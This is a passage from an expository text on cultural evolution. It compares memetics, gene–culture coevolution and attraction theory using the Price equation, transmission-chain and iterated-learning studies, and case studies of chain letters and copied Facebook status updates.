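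The two senses of "attractor" can apply to different numbers, as in a model of smoking that Claidière and Sperber published in 2007. Each person in the model smokes between zero and thirty cigarettes a day. New smokers choose someone to imitate and then tend to shift toward five or twenty-five. If they choose at random, most of the population ends up near those two numbers. If they strongly prefer to imitate people who smoke ten a day, most end up near ten, although the tendency to shift toward five or twenty-five hasn't changed. In that case, five and twenty-five are attractors in the sense that individuals tend to shift toward them, and ten is an attractor in the sense that most of the population ends up near it.

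Claidière and colleagues define an attractor as any type whose relative frequency tends to increase over time. This definition can give awkward results, as the folktale village shows. If every storyteller starts with a wolf, the bear's share grows from nothing to 20 per cent. The bear is therefore the attractor, even though four out of five storytellers in the village prefer the wolf.

Buskell also finds that attraction theorists group very different causes together as factors of attraction. These include the ways people rebuild what they learn, features of the environment such as the presence of clay, and whatever motivates people to adopt a custom. Morin's example of the last is the Manchu haircut, a shaved head with a braid at the back, which the Qing emperors imposed on their subjects on pain of death. Men adopted it because of that threat, not because they misremembered an earlier haircut.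 A theory that treats this edict and the structure of human colour vision as the same general kind of cause can accommodate almost anything, and Buskell asks for a better classification. Scott-Phillips and colleagues defend the breadth, arguing that an explanation of culture that ignored the environment would defeat its own purpose. They sort the factors into psychological and ecological, and into more global and more local, which is a first step towards the classification Buskell wants.

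Attraction theorists have since tightened the definition of "attractor". Scott-Phillips and colleagues reserve the term for a type that is relatively common and stable because of attraction, and in 2024 Claidière and Sperber described attractors as clusters that convergent transformations produce. By this standard, the smokers who cluster at ten a day are not at an attractor, because they got there by choosing whom to imitate. The newer definition is clearer but harder to apply. Researchers who find that most people in a population tell the same story must now learn how each person came to tell it that way before calling the story an attractor.

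## Whether cultural items are copied or rebuilt

To explain why people tell a story a certain way, a researcher has to find out what each teller took from the previous one and what each supplied. Memetics, gene–culture coevolution and attraction theory disagree first about how much people copy and how much they supply themselves. Dawkins's theory needs fairly faithful copying, because selection can't build on an improvement that vanishes at the next telling. Sperber thinks people rebuild most of what they learn, and the anthropologist Scott Atran (2001) agrees in *The Trouble with Memes*, calling high-fidelity transmission of culture "the exception, not the rule". Boyd, Richerson and Henrich think the answer matters less than either side supposes, since a population can inherit a custom reliably even if its members are poor at learning it.

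### Selection and transmission in one equation

The theorem by George Price that Edmonds recommended to memeticists, which biologists usually call the Price equation, puts the dispute in an exact form. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, use it too:

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

The first term is the change in the average of a feature $z$ due to selection, and the second is the change due to transmission. The covariance is positive when items with more of the feature leave more descendants, $w$. The transmission term gives more weight to items with more descendants.

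Suppose that half of 100 messages contain a request to forward them. A message has $z = 1$ if it contains the request and $z = 0$ if it doesn't, so $\bar z$ is the share with the request. Each message with the request leaves three descendants and each message without it leaves one, so the average number of descendants is $\bar w = 2$. If every descendant matches its source, 150 of the 200 messages in the next generation contain the request, and its share rises from 50 to 75 per cent. The covariance of $w$ and $z$ is the average of $wz$ minus the product of the two averages, which is $1.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. Dividing this by $\bar w$ gives 0.25, which accounts for the whole rise.

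Now let 40 per cent of the descendants of those requests drop the request. Only 90 of the 200 messages carry it, and its share falls to 45 per cent. Selection is as strong as before, but transmission outweighs it:

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{0.5}{2} + \frac{-0.6}{2} = 0.25 - 0.30 = -0.05$$

However, the request's share stops falling at 40 per cent, where the gain from selection offsets the loss in transmission. The request would die out only if readers dropped it more than two times in three.

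This bears on one of Sperber's objections to memes. He pointed out that a gene may change once in a million copyings, so even a tiny advantage can accumulate, while a story changes nearly every time someone tells it. Gil-White (2008), in *Let the meme be (a meme)*, replies that no rate of change is too high if selection is strong enough. He takes the principle from the biologist G. C. Williams, who defined a gene partly by whether selection on it is several times stronger than its own tendency to change. The messages show that his arithmetic is right. A threefold advantage can sustain a request that is lost in 40 per cent of copyings, while a 1 per cent advantage can't make up for losses of more than about 1 per cent. But keeping one simple feature in circulation is easier than building a complicated one. When 40 per cent of copyings lose the request, a line of messages keeps it for only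 two and a half copyings on average, which leaves little time for anyone to improve on it.

The share could also rise to 75 per cent without selection. This would happen if all 100 messages left two descendants each, every request survived, and half the people who received a plain message added a request because the news seemed urgent. As with the shortened nursery rhyme, distinguishing the two histories would require a record of which message came from which.

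For genes, the transmission term is usually close to zero. In *What is cultural evolution like?*, the behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle (2017) explains that the machinery that copies DNA works the same way whatever a stretch of DNA does, so its mistakes don't lean in any particular direction. People, however, are influenced by the content of what they pass on. Frequent words tend to be shorter than rare ones, and Darwin thought that shorter words won a struggle for life. This would be selection if learners heard several forms of a word and took up the shortest. But speakers may also shorten the words they use most, as they turned "refrigerator" into "fridge", and then the change happens in transmission. Nettle doesn't think the two explanations exclude each other, and we can't tell from the words alone how much each contributed.

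### Chains of people

Psychologists can record each step as people pass on an idea, which historical records usually don't show. In a transmission chain, one participant learns something and passes it to a second, who passes it to a third, as in the game of telephone. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) explains that researchers have used such chains to find out what kinds of content people transmit best. The stories about bloodletting that survived retelling are an example.

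Nettle points out that everyone in a simple chain has exactly one successor, like the storytellers in the folktale village, so the selection term is zero by design. Yet the material changes quickly and in regular ways, often within half a dozen links. Artificial communication systems become grammatically regular, random rhythms acquire the alternation of strong and weak beats found in music, and complicated statistical relationships turn into simple, memorable ones. These experiments show that people can produce orderly, apparently well-designed material without selection among versions. Because the experiments exclude selection, though, they can't tell us whether it is weak outside the laboratory.

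Whether selection is zero also depends on what one counts as an item. Some experimenters start a chain of learners with a made-up language in which every meaning has an unrelated label, and let each participant learn from only part of it. Kirby, Griffiths and Smith (2014), in *Iterated learning and the evolution of language*, report that the languages come to have complex expressions made of meaningful parts. They describe this structure as an adaptive response "by language itself" to the narrow bottleneck of learning. If the item is the whole language, each language has one descendant, and all the change occurs in transmission. But a learner can work out a general rule from a few examples, while she can learn an arbitrary label only if she sees it. If the items are rules and labels, the rules are passed on more often, which is selection among the parts of a language. A memeticist could fairly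 claim these experiments as evidence, even though the languages in them don't compete with each other.

Scott-Phillips (2017), in *A simple (experimental) demonstration that cultural evolution is not replicative, but reconstructive*, turned Sperber's thought experiment about a scribble and a star into a real experiment contrasting copying with reconstruction. He concludes that ordinary cultural transmission is reconstructive. He also argues that if people copy a stable tradition, one has to explain how they do so accurately, whereas if they rebuild it, one has to explain why some forms are easy to produce again and others are not. This argument is more secure than his conclusion about ordinary transmission. An experiment can show that the two processes leave different traces, but it can't establish which is normal in culture, because that depends on how much of culture resembles the items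 in the experiment.

A chain in which nothing changes is the hardest to interpret. Strachan, Curioni and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes in cultural transmission*, note that learners who copy and learners who rebuild can then produce the same thing. They suggest looking at cases where someone demonstrating a skill has a reason to distort it. For example, a tennis coach may serve in slow motion so that her pupil can follow. A pupil who copied everything would also serve in slow motion, while one who worked out what she meant would serve at full speed.

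Strachan and colleagues used a short piece of music to test whether learners copy or rebuild what they observe. Learners watched a musician play it either as a demonstration for students or as a performance for an audience, and both purposes gave him reasons to alter his timing. The learners had to play the right notes in the right order ten times in a row before continuing, so the test concerned only timing. Their timing should have clustered around the altered version if they copied it, and moved back toward how he played with no special purpose if they rebuilt it. Strachan and colleagues report that the method can distinguish copying from rebuilding. They measured tempo and rhythm separately because a learner may copy one and rebuild the other.

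Their design has a weakness, though. The learners watched one of the musician's practice takes before the altered version, so that they would recognise the changes as deliberate. A learner who went back to the ordinary timing might have inferred what the musician intended, or might have remembered the practice take and copied it.

Copying plays a larger part in experiments with objects. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues had 14 chains of five people improve a wheel, giving each person five trials. They found that a chain can improve its technology without understanding it. People who don't know why an arrangement works can't rebuild it from its purpose, so they have to copy it from the wheel in front of them.

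Theorists of cultural evolution long treated social learning as simple replication because this made their models easier to work with. Derex, Feron and colleagues remarked in *Social learning and the replication process* (2015) that nobody had carefully assessed how well replication describes real learning, although Sperber and the modellers had by then been in dispute for nearly twenty years.

### Reliable populations of unreliable learners

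Henrich and Boyd were willing to grant Sperber's description of how people learn, which they regarded as an empirical matter and thought plausible for much of culture. But they denied that it implies selection can't stabilise or improve a tradition, and they built three mathematical models to show why it doesn't.

One of them is the model of beliefs about the moon, which Henrich and Boyd also apply to farming contracts. In Illinois, nearly all contracts between landowners and the farmers who work their land either split the crop equally or give the landowner two shares for every one the farmer gets. Henrich and Boyd suggest that simple ratios are easier to remember than something like 1.38 to 3.13, so people who come across an odd contract take it for one of the familiar ones. In their model, each person's idea of a fair contract is a number $x$ between 0, for equal shares, and 1, for two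 to one. Learners shift the value they observe toward 0 or 1, depending on which side it falls, and they are slightly more likely to learn from people with a high $x$.

In a simulation with 200 people, each learner covers half the distance to the nearer attractor, so an idea at 0.8 becomes 0.9, then 0.95, and passes 0.99 within five steps. Intermediate contracts soon disappear, and what remains obeys

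$$\Delta p = \frac{p\,(\bar w_1 - \bar w)}{\bar w}$$

where $p$ is the share of people who believe in two to one, $\bar w_1$ is how often others learn from them on average, and $\bar w$ is the same average for everybody. Biologists use this equation for competing replicators. A person at 1 is only 5 per cent more likely to attract a learner than a person at 0, but nothing else now affects the outcome. If 40 per cent of people believe in two to one when the intermediate ideas have gone, some fifty further steps bring the figure to 90 per cent. The attractors decide which contracts are possible, and weak selection decides which of them wins.

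This result is open to Claidière and Sperber's objection that nobody in the model ever moves from one attractor to another. Learners rebuild the exact number, but they always end up on the same side of the line as the person they learn from. If just over 5 per cent of those who learn from a believer in two to one came to believe in equal shares instead, and nobody moved the other way, the two-to-one contract would die out despite its advantage. A population with strong attractors therefore behaves like a population of replicators only if people rarely move between attractors.

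Henrich and Boyd's model of conformity addresses this kind of straying. In the model, people hold either belief A or belief B, and a learner observing another person mistakes one belief for the other 20 per cent of the time. If everybody starts with A and each person learns from one other, the share of A falls to 80 per cent, then 68, 61 and 56, and soon approaches an even split. If each learner instead observes ten people and adopts whichever belief seems more common, the mistakes mostly cancel out. In a population that holds only A, a learner adopts B only if she misreads more than half of the ten, or misreads exactly half and then guesses wrong. This happens about 2 per cent of the time, a tenth of the error rate for a single observation. The share of A settles at about 97 per cent, and a neighbouring population that started with B keeps B just as reliably.

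A population can therefore inherit a belief accurately even when individuals copy it inaccurately. Conformity also doesn't prevent change. Henrich and Boyd show that if people who hold belief A are twice as successful, and learners prefer to copy successful people, A can spread despite the copying mistakes. But in their model, each learner has many people to observe and only two beliefs to choose from. A village's rule about whom one may marry could meet these conditions, but a long story that a child hears from one grandmother doesn't, because the child has no other versions to compare it with.

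Their remaining model contains no exact copies at all. Everyone tries to learn a skill, such as making arrows, from the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than that person, but the results vary and an occasional lucky mistake is an improvement. The group's average skill changes by

$$\Delta\bar z = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

where $\alpha$ is how far learners typically fall short, $\beta$ measures how much their results vary, and $N$ is the number of learners. Skill rises when the group is large enough for somebody to do better than the master, since everyone then learns from that person. If $\alpha$ is five times $\beta$, this takes 84 learners, and if it is seven times $\beta$, it takes 616. Henrich has used the model to explain why the people of Tasmania lost much of their technology over the last 8,000 years, which he attributes to a sudden drop in their numbers.

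The model makes adaptation easier by assuming that every learner can find and observe the best person. Even so, it refutes the claim that adaptation is impossible when people copy badly. Henrich and Boyd observe that this also counts against Dawkins, who thought selection needed discrete units. A canoe refined over generations isn't by itself evidence for memes if builders who never copy exactly could have refined it in the same way.

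### Learners who share expectations

The psychologists Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, approached the matter from the other side and worked out where a chain ends up if its members always interpret what they learn. Their learners follow Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

$$P(h\mid d) = \frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

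Here $h$ is a hypothesis, such as a possible language, and $d$ is the data, such as a few sentences that the previous learner produced. The prior $P(h)$ is the probability a learner gives the hypothesis before seeing the data. $P(d\mid h)$ is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and $P(d)$ is the probability of the data over all hypotheses. The posterior $P(h\mid d)$ is the learner's revised probability for the hypothesis. Each learner then samples a hypothesis, picking one at random in proportion to its posterior, and produces new data for the next learner.

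Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability of finding a given hypothesis in such a chain converges on its prior, whatever the first learner believed and however much data each learner sees. The main step is short. If the data occur as often as the learners expect, averaging the posterior over all possible data gives back the prior:

$$\sum_d P(h\mid d)\,P(d) = P(h)$$

So a chain that has reached the prior stays there. Chains that start elsewhere move toward it because the original data enter only once, while the prior affects every learner. (The proof assumes that learners can in principle move from any hypothesis to any other.)

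In one example, a word has two possible meanings, A and B, and everyone initially gives A a probability of 80 per cent. Each learner hears her predecessor use the word once, in a context that indicates the predecessor's meaning nine times out of ten. If the context indicates A, her probability for A rises to 97 per cent, and if it indicates B, it falls to 31. When the first speaker means B, the chance that the next learner means A is 37 per cent. For the learners after her it is 57, 68 and 74 per cent, and it approaches 80. If each learner hears the word three times, a speaker who means B passes that meaning on 89 per cent of the time, rather than 63. The chance of A then rises much more slowly, reaching only 61 per cent after ten learners, but it still approaches 80.

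Better copying at each link therefore delays the outcome without changing it. Eventually, such a chain retains nothing of what its first member said. The wolf and the bear in the folktale village settle at 80 and 20 per cent for the same mathematical reason. Griffiths and Kalish also explain where the numbers in such a table might come from.

The result depends on how people choose. If learners always adopt the most probable hypothesis, both the prior and the amount of data affect where the chain ends up. In the example with a single use of the word, these learners follow what they hear, since a use that points to B lowers the probability of A to 31 per cent. The chain then spends half its time at each meaning, so the prior has no effect on the outcome. If the prior for A is instead 95 per cent, they choose A whatever they hear, and B disappears for good. Griffiths and Kalish cite evidence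 that people often match their choices to probabilities, but a small change in this assumption makes a large difference. The link between the prior and the outcome is also weaker in later models in which learners hear several speakers or the world affects what people talk about.

Experiments support the basic prediction. In *Iterated Learning*, Michael Kalish and colleagues (2007) ran chains in which people learned how one quantity depends on another, and found that the chains converged on relationships that reflected the learners' biases. Researchers now also use chains to measure the biases people bring to a task. An international team used a game of telephone with images, played online by more than 9,000 people, to map how people remember locations (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2021).

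This evidence supports attraction theory, but it doesn't settle where the expectations come from. Griffiths and Kalish warn against treating the prior as innate, since it also covers limits on memory and what a person has learned elsewhere. *Model 16*, a chapter in Alex Mesoudi's online modelling course, likewise lists culturally acquired expectations alongside innate ones. A chain of English speakers who turn strange stories into familiar ones may be falling back on stories they heard as children. Each retelling is then a reconstruction, but copying may help explain where the familiar stories came from.

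### Fidelity by medium

Sperber's third condition requires that a copy get its resemblance from the original and not from the person who makes it. One test is to make a pointless change to the original and see whether it appears in the copy. A programmer who copies a file copies its bugs, while a colleague who rewrites the program from a description may make mistakes, but not usually the same ones. Scholars use shared errors to trace the descent of manuscripts because two scribes may independently arrive at the same correct word but seldom at the same strange mistake.

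By this test, the medium matters a great deal:

| Item | What comes from the earlier version | What the person supplies | Does it satisfy Sperber's third condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photocopied page or computer file | Every mark, including mistakes | Nothing | Yes |
| Text that a scribe copies by hand | Most of the wording | Corrections, including wrong ones | Mostly |
| Prayer that people recite in a language they don't understand | The sounds and their order | Their own accent | Mostly |
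| Driving on the left or the right | Which side | How to drive | Yes, for the side |
| Story that someone retells | The plot and the main characters | Wording and much of the detail | For the plot at most |
| Five-pointed star drawn from memory | Which familiar shape to draw | The shape itself | No |
| Contagious laughter | When to laugh | The laugh | No |

The prayer satisfies the condition because its reciters can't fill a gap by working out what the sentence must have meant, so they have to rely on a book or on the people praying beside them. Reciting in unison also works somewhat like Henrich and Boyd's conformity, since the group's voices cover one person's slip. Nettle's example is the rule of the road, where drivers want only to be on the same side as everyone else and so have no preference that could push the rule in either direction. He considers such cases untypical because people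 usually have other reasons to care about what they pass on.

Writing, printing and computer files let people pass on content they care about without distorting it. A person who forwards an article decides whether it is worth sending but doesn't change its wording. That decision affects how many copies are made, and the copying hardly changes the content, so nearly all change falls into Price's selection term, as it does for genes. The replicator view is therefore strongest for material such as printed chain letters and copied status updates. In conversation, a speaker decides what is worth repeating and rephrases it at the same time, which makes the selection and transmission terms hard to separate.

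Faithful copying can also go on for a long time without any selection. Nettle belongs to a cross-country running league in the north-east of England that is about 120 years old. Its members used to chase "hares" across the countryside as a pack, until an official called the Whipper-In let them sprint for the finish. After 1950 they raced one another from start to finish, and later they added handicaps for the fastest runners and divisions for the teams. The league has a written constitution, so the rules stay the same from season to season unless the committee votes to change them. They are therefore copied more faithfully than most stories or songs. But the region has only ever had one such league, so its rules were never selected over a rival set, and the committee added the handicaps because it thought they would make the races better.

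## Whether an idea can be for its own spread

People have copied the running league's rules faithfully for decades, but none of those rules exists because it helped the rules spread. The second question that divides memeticists from their rivals is whether ideas ever have features that are "for" their own spread. The two sides often mean different things when they say that an idea "wants" to spread.

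### Three readings

Some chain letters promise good luck to people who send on copies and threaten misfortune to people who don't. Someone who says that such a letter "wants" to be copied may mean only that readers feel a pull to copy it. This is a figure of speech, like saying that water wants to run downhill, and it implies nothing about how the letter came to contain a threat.

The remark can also be a claim about selected effects. These are effects that explain why a feature exists, because earlier variants that had the effect left more copies. In *Agential thinking*, the philosopher Walter Veit (2021) repeats a standard example: the heart's function is to pump blood, while the beating sound it makes is an accident. Veit reports that most philosophers of biology now accept selected effects as a way of talking about purposes in nature without a designer. On this reading, the letter contains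 a threat because letters with threats left more copies than letters without them.

On the third reading, the letter is an agent. Veit defines agential thinking as modelling something as making a choice to achieve a goal, and he notes that this needs more justification than talk of functions does. The letter is a sheet of paper, so it doesn't choose anything, and it has no goals even if an AI agent that passes it on has goals of some kind.

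The strong claim in Dawkins's chapter was that some features of ideas exist because they help those ideas spread. Only the reading about selected effects turns this into something researchers can test. A figure of speech leaves out the history, and agency adds a mind that the history doesn't need. A feature of an idea is for the idea's own spread, in this sense, if it meets four conditions:

1. People pass on versions with the feature more often than versions without it.
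2. The feature is inherited, so that copies of a version that has it usually have it too.
3. The feature is there because earlier versions that had it spread more.
4. Neither an author's intention nor the hosts' preferences explain the feature as well.

The third condition is stricter than the first. The threat of hell fire, for instance, could meet the first but not the third if priests had added it for their own ends. The fourth is needed for cases like the barb on a fishhook. The barb could meet the first three conditions, since people copied barbed hooks more often than plain ones. But they did so because barbs hold fish, so it makes more sense to say that the barb is for holding fish. The fourth condition is a matter of degree, because intentions, preferences and selection can all contribute to the same feature.

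### Is the claim empty?

Critics of memetics often object that "it spreads because it is good at spreading" explains nothing. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner, in *Darwinism Memes And Creativity*, calls this the tautology problem. In *Memes or minds*, a chapter of her later book, she says memeticists explain which ideas spread through a culture by the survival of the fittest meme. If the fittest meme is whichever one spread, the explanation is circular. In the book's *Conclusion*, she calls the analogies behind memetics "either wrong or trivial".

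The way out is to name a feature and leave fitness out of it. "Letters with a threat leave more copies than letters without one" could turn out to be false. Testing it also requires some idea of what would happen if the wording made no difference, and the answer is surprising. Suppose that every existing copy of a text is equally likely to be the next one somebody copies, whatever it says, and that a small share of copies contain a change. Statisticians call this a Yule process. When changes are very rare, the chance that a version ends up with exactly $y$ copies is

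$$P(y) = \frac{1}{y(y+1)}$$

Half of all versions then exist in a single copy, one in a hundred reaches at least 100 copies, and one in ten thousand reaches at least 10,000. The most common version may be thousands of times as common as a typical one because it appeared early and had some luck. It is therefore a mistake to call it "fit" because it is common, and since a claim about fitness can be wrong, it isn't empty.

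### Do people's minds explain everything?

Another objection is that the hosts' psychology fully explains why an idea spreads. People copy a chain letter because they are afraid of bad luck, and memes seem to add nothing to that explanation.

Kronfeldner makes a deeper version of this objection, which Arran Gare summarizes in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The processes that determine which DNA sequences survive don't influence how DNA replicates. She argues that nothing in culture replicates this way, because the same minds that judge ideas also reproduce and alter them.

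In conversation, an idea's content affects how accurately people repeat it, though this only makes selection there harder to measure. A photocopier, however, copies a dull letter as accurately as a frightening one.

The simpler version of the objection is incomplete because fear of bad luck explains why a threat works on a reader, but not why her letter contains one. Equally superstitious people received letters without threats. Perhaps someone who understood this fear added the threat deliberately, or letters varied and people copied the frightening ones more. Both explanations involve psychology, so we can't use it to choose between them.

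Gil-White takes a middle position. He thinks some ideas become more popular than others largely because of the psychology of social learning, and that only some rather specialized memes look designed for their own spread. This suggests looking for such memes among items that have little else to recommend them.

### Metaphors and hidden agents

Some critics object to the metaphors Dennett uses for memes. He says, for example, that a cultural item can "exploit its hosts as vectors", and he puts "efforts" in quotation marks when he compares memes to viruses that make people sneeze. The critics argue that such metaphors credit memes with intending, competing and planning, which draws attention away from the people who learn, remember and reproduce a behaviour. They add that the substance of Dennett's argument can be stated without the metaphors.

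Critics are right that talk of what a meme wants can be restated in plain terms, and anyone who uses such language should be able to restate it. "The belief in large sabbats exploited frightened judges" becomes "judges who held this belief ran bigger trials, bigger trials got more publicity, and so more people learned this version of the belief." The restatement specifies who did what, and a historian can check each step. If a sentence about what a meme wants cannot be restated this way, it makes no claim about selected effects. The objection refutes the idea that memes are agents, but it leaves the claim about selection intact.

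Godfrey-Smith has the same worry about biology. Veit quotes him calling the view of evolution as a contest between entities with agendas "something of a trap", because it is useful in some contexts but hard to stop using. The blog post *Reply to Peter Godfrey-Smith on selfish memes* (2013) reprints a passage in which he explains the view's appeal. He thinks people find two kinds of story especially gripping. One is about a large, kind agent who arranges everything for the best. The other is about small hidden agents that work against us, and his examples are demons, Freud's ego and id, and selfish genes and memes.

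Dennett replied in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of Godfrey-Smith's book, pointing out that biologists in every branch of the subject talk about strategies and interests. He wrote that he had expected to find many researchers in the book whom such talk had misled, but found none.

In the reply printed with the reviews by Dennett and colleagues, Godfrey-Smith admits that he hadn't drawn up such a list. He accepts selection and adaptation but objects to the further step of looking for an underlying agent that benefits, and he gives a case from the biologists Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli where that step goes wrong. Some organisms carry a gene A and others a gene B. Each gene makes its carrier produce a chemical that helps its neighbours, to its own disadvantage. No organism can carry both, because the combination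 is lethal. If carriers of A live next to carriers of B, while organisms that produce nothing live next to one another, both genes spread, even though carriers of A never help other carriers of A. Anyone who believed that altruism survives only when a selfish gene receives the benefits would expect it to die out here.

In the folktale village with its wolves and bears, asking who benefits would also lead a researcher to look for something that doesn't exist. Dennett's *cui bono* question helps generate hypotheses about an idea, but people go wrong when they treat a plausible answer as evidence.

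### Chain letters

Chain letters about luck contain little except reasons to copy them, so they are a good place to look for the specialized memes Gil-White has in mind. *Chain Letter Evolution* (VanArsdale, 1998) traces them to "letters from heaven", which claimed to come from God and circulated in Europe for centuries. Shorter, more secular letters appeared in the United States after 1900. They promised good luck for copying them and bad luck for failing to, and billions circulated over the next hundred years.

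Bennett, Li and Ma (2003), in *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, worked out the family tree of 33 versions of one chain letter, collected between 1980 and 1995. The versions average about 2,000 characters, and among them they have 15 different titles, 23 names for an office employee in the text and 25 names for the supposed author. Nearly all are faded photocopies of typed pages. Bennett and colleagues infer that people photocopied a letter until it was barely legible, and somebody then retyped it and made mistakes.

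To build the tree, they needed a measure of how closely two letters are related. Counting differences works badly, because short letters have fewer differences and sentences sometimes change places. They used a compression program instead, which shrinks a file by finding repetitions in it. If two letters have a lot in common, the program can shrink them much further together than separately. Their measure amounts to

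$$R = \frac{C(x) + C(y) - C(xy)}{C(xy)}$$

where $C(x)$ and $C(y)$ are the compressed sizes of the two letters and $C(xy)$ is the size when the program compresses them together. Two letters that shrink to 800 characters each and to 1,000 together have a relatedness of 0.6. Identical letters score 1 and unrelated ones 0. Standard software then turned these scores into a tree, and Bennett and colleagues chose one of the oldest letters to mark its root.

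The tree is strong evidence of inheritance. In the older letters, a General Welch (or Walsh, or Wales) "lost his life". In a later group he is Gene Welch, who "lost his wife", and "before his death" has become "before her death" to match. A sum grows from $775,000 to $7,755,000 and then drops to $7,755. Nobody would arrive at these details independently, so the letters meet Sperber's condition that a copy get its resemblance from the original. The change from "his" to "her" shows that some retypers were also making sense of what they read.

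One letter combines details from two separate branches, and Bennett and colleagues conclude that its writer had two letters to hand. Critics of memes sometimes say that evolution doesn't allow branches to mix like this. Dennett answers that bacteria and other microbes exchange genes between lineages all the time, and that most evolution on Earth has happened among them.

It is less certain that particular features made people copy the letters more. Bennett and colleagues report that the parts necessary for a letter's "viability" don't change at all, while the misfortunes that befall people who break the chain change more, and unfamiliar names change most. They compare this to enzymes, whose active sites hardly vary because most changes there would stop the enzyme from working. Letters that lost the request for copies may similarly have stopped being copied. But a person who retypes a letter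 to send it on knows what it is for and will probably take care over the request, which would produce the same pattern. Nobody knows how many letters people threw away.

The best candidate for a selected effect is the clause "provided you in turn send it back out", which someone added near the base of the tree. It seems to make the promised luck depend on copying, and later letters inherited it. To meet the third condition, letters with the clause must have done better because of it, which the tree can't show. One branch shares a mention of St Jude and a payment of $470,000, and it is hard to believe that people were keener to copy $470,000 than the earlier $70,000. Such details become common because they are in a letter that does well for some other reason, or by luck. The clause might have spread the same way. The evidence would be much better if similar clauses had entered several branches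 separately and each of those branches had then grown faster than its neighbours.

The fourth condition seems more likely to be met here than in most of culture. VanArsdale writes that some letters accumulated copying errors, offhand comments and "calculated innovations" that helped them prevail over others. The writer's intention explains a calculated innovation, at least at first. But if some of the errors and offhand comments made people send more copies, selection explains their success better than design does. A letter that offers only luck also brings its author no obvious income.

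The readers' preferences are harder to judge. People who send the letter on may sincerely want to avoid misfortune or bring their friends luck, but most had no wish to copy anything until it arrived. The letter created the worry that copying relieves, so readers' existing preferences can't fully explain why they copy it.

### Copied status updates

Chain letters have a good family tree but no record of how often people copied each version. For a few years, Facebook posts had both. In April 2009 Facebook raised its 160-character limit on status updates, which left room for a message and a request to pass it on. It had no "share" button yet, so users who liked a friend's update copied and pasted it into their own. In *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) identified 4,087 such texts, which with all their variants amounted to more than 460 million posts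 by October 2011. Using anonymized data, they matched each post to the most similar earlier post by one of the user's friends.

One popular text said that no one should die because they cannot afford health care or go broke because they get sick. It asked readers who agreed to post it as their status for the rest of the day. Users copied this version more than 470,000 times. Another 60,000 copies began with "thinks that", to follow the user's name. Adamic and colleagues define the mutation rate as the share of copies that contain a new edit. For this text it was 0.11, so a line of copies had about an even chance of staying unchanged through six successive copyings. When somebody changed "the rest of the day" to "the next 24 hours", later copies in that line kept the change. This is the clearest evidence of inheritance in any of the human cases, and it comes from a medium that made exact copying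 easy.

A few texts had mutation rates above 0.5 because readers were meant to change them. These were games in which users added details such as their place of birth or the weight of their babies. Two people from the same large city would often post identical words without either having copied the city from the other. So even on Facebook, identical texts sometimes came from people independently adding the same detail, as Sperber would expect.

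Most of the differences in popularity between versions could be explained without reference to their wording. Adamic and colleagues compared the texts with the Yule process, in which every post is equally likely to be copied. In 121 of the 123 texts with the most variants, popularity followed the kind of curve that this process produces. The texts also did not settle on a best version. Mutation rates stayed constant over time, and popular versions produced altered copies as readily as unpopular ones did.

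Versions containing "paste if you agree" had on average 2.84 times as many copies as other versions of the same text. The ratio was 2.85 for "see how many people" and 2.59 for "please post this as". Nearly every text already asked readers to copy it, because Adamic and colleagues found the texts by searching for words such as "copy" and "repost". The ratios therefore compare one way of asking with another and don't show how many more copies a text gets with a request than without one.

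The ratios also probably exaggerate the advantage, because versions with a phrase can average more copies even if the phrase makes no difference to anyone. If a text contains such a phrase from the beginning, one copy in ten contains an edit, and three edits in ten break the phrase, then by the time the text has 100,000 posts, the versions with the phrase will average about 14 copies each and those without it about 6, a ratio of 2.3. This happens because each edit that breaks the phrase creates another version without it, which starts from a single copy. In the actual posts, edits often changed the requests, which tended to come at the end of a text. The last four words of the most popular version were missing from about half of the other versions. A fairer test would count how many copies each post led to, with and without the phrase. The links between posts that Adamic and colleagues reconstructed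 should make this possible.

A better example is a dare, which typically says that 95 per cent of readers won't copy the text but that the 5 per cent with some good quality will. The pattern "won't … will" appeared in at least one version of 144 different texts, and the versions with it averaged 10.98 copies, compared with 7.05 overall. In 102 of the 144 cases, the person who added it to the text had already used it in another or had a friend who had. People had apparently met the dare in one successful text and added it to another, so it got into new texts because earlier ones with it had spread. This comes closest to meeting the third condition, but it doesn't show that the earlier texts spread because of the dare, and the comparison of averages has some of the same bias as before.

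The Facebook texts meet the fourth condition least well. Whoever wrote the health-care message presumably wanted people to see it, and asking readers to copy it is an obvious way to achieve that. Adamic and colleagues point out that people can deliberately create variants to make a message spread, which has no equivalent in biological mutation.

The users' preferences mattered too. Adamic and colleagues placed users who stated their politics on a scale from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). People who posted the health-care versions averaged −0.87, and those who posted a version blaming the government for deaths averaged +0.88. A joke about people who can't afford beer appealed to both sides, averaging +0.22. Political agreement explains much of who copied which version, but it doesn't explain the requests for copies, which appeared in nearly all the texts whatever their politics.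 The writers' wish for an audience explains those requests.

Adamic and colleagues also quote Humphrey's remark that memes are living structures, attributing it to Dawkins, and say they apply the concept more rigorously. Their data support inheritance and perhaps some selection, neither of which requires a text to be alive or to want anything.

Nobody could repeat the study in the same form on Facebook today. *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) notes that users can now press "Share" instead of copying and pasting. Popular posts still spread more than others, but a shared post is an exact copy, so users no longer produce the small changes in wording that selection could build on.

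### A duty to convert others

A duty to convert others is the closest thing in religion to a request for copies. It plausibly meets the first condition, because believers who feel the duty will tell more people about their faith than those who don't. It can also meet the second, because scriptures preserve such commands accurately, even if some congregations ignore them.

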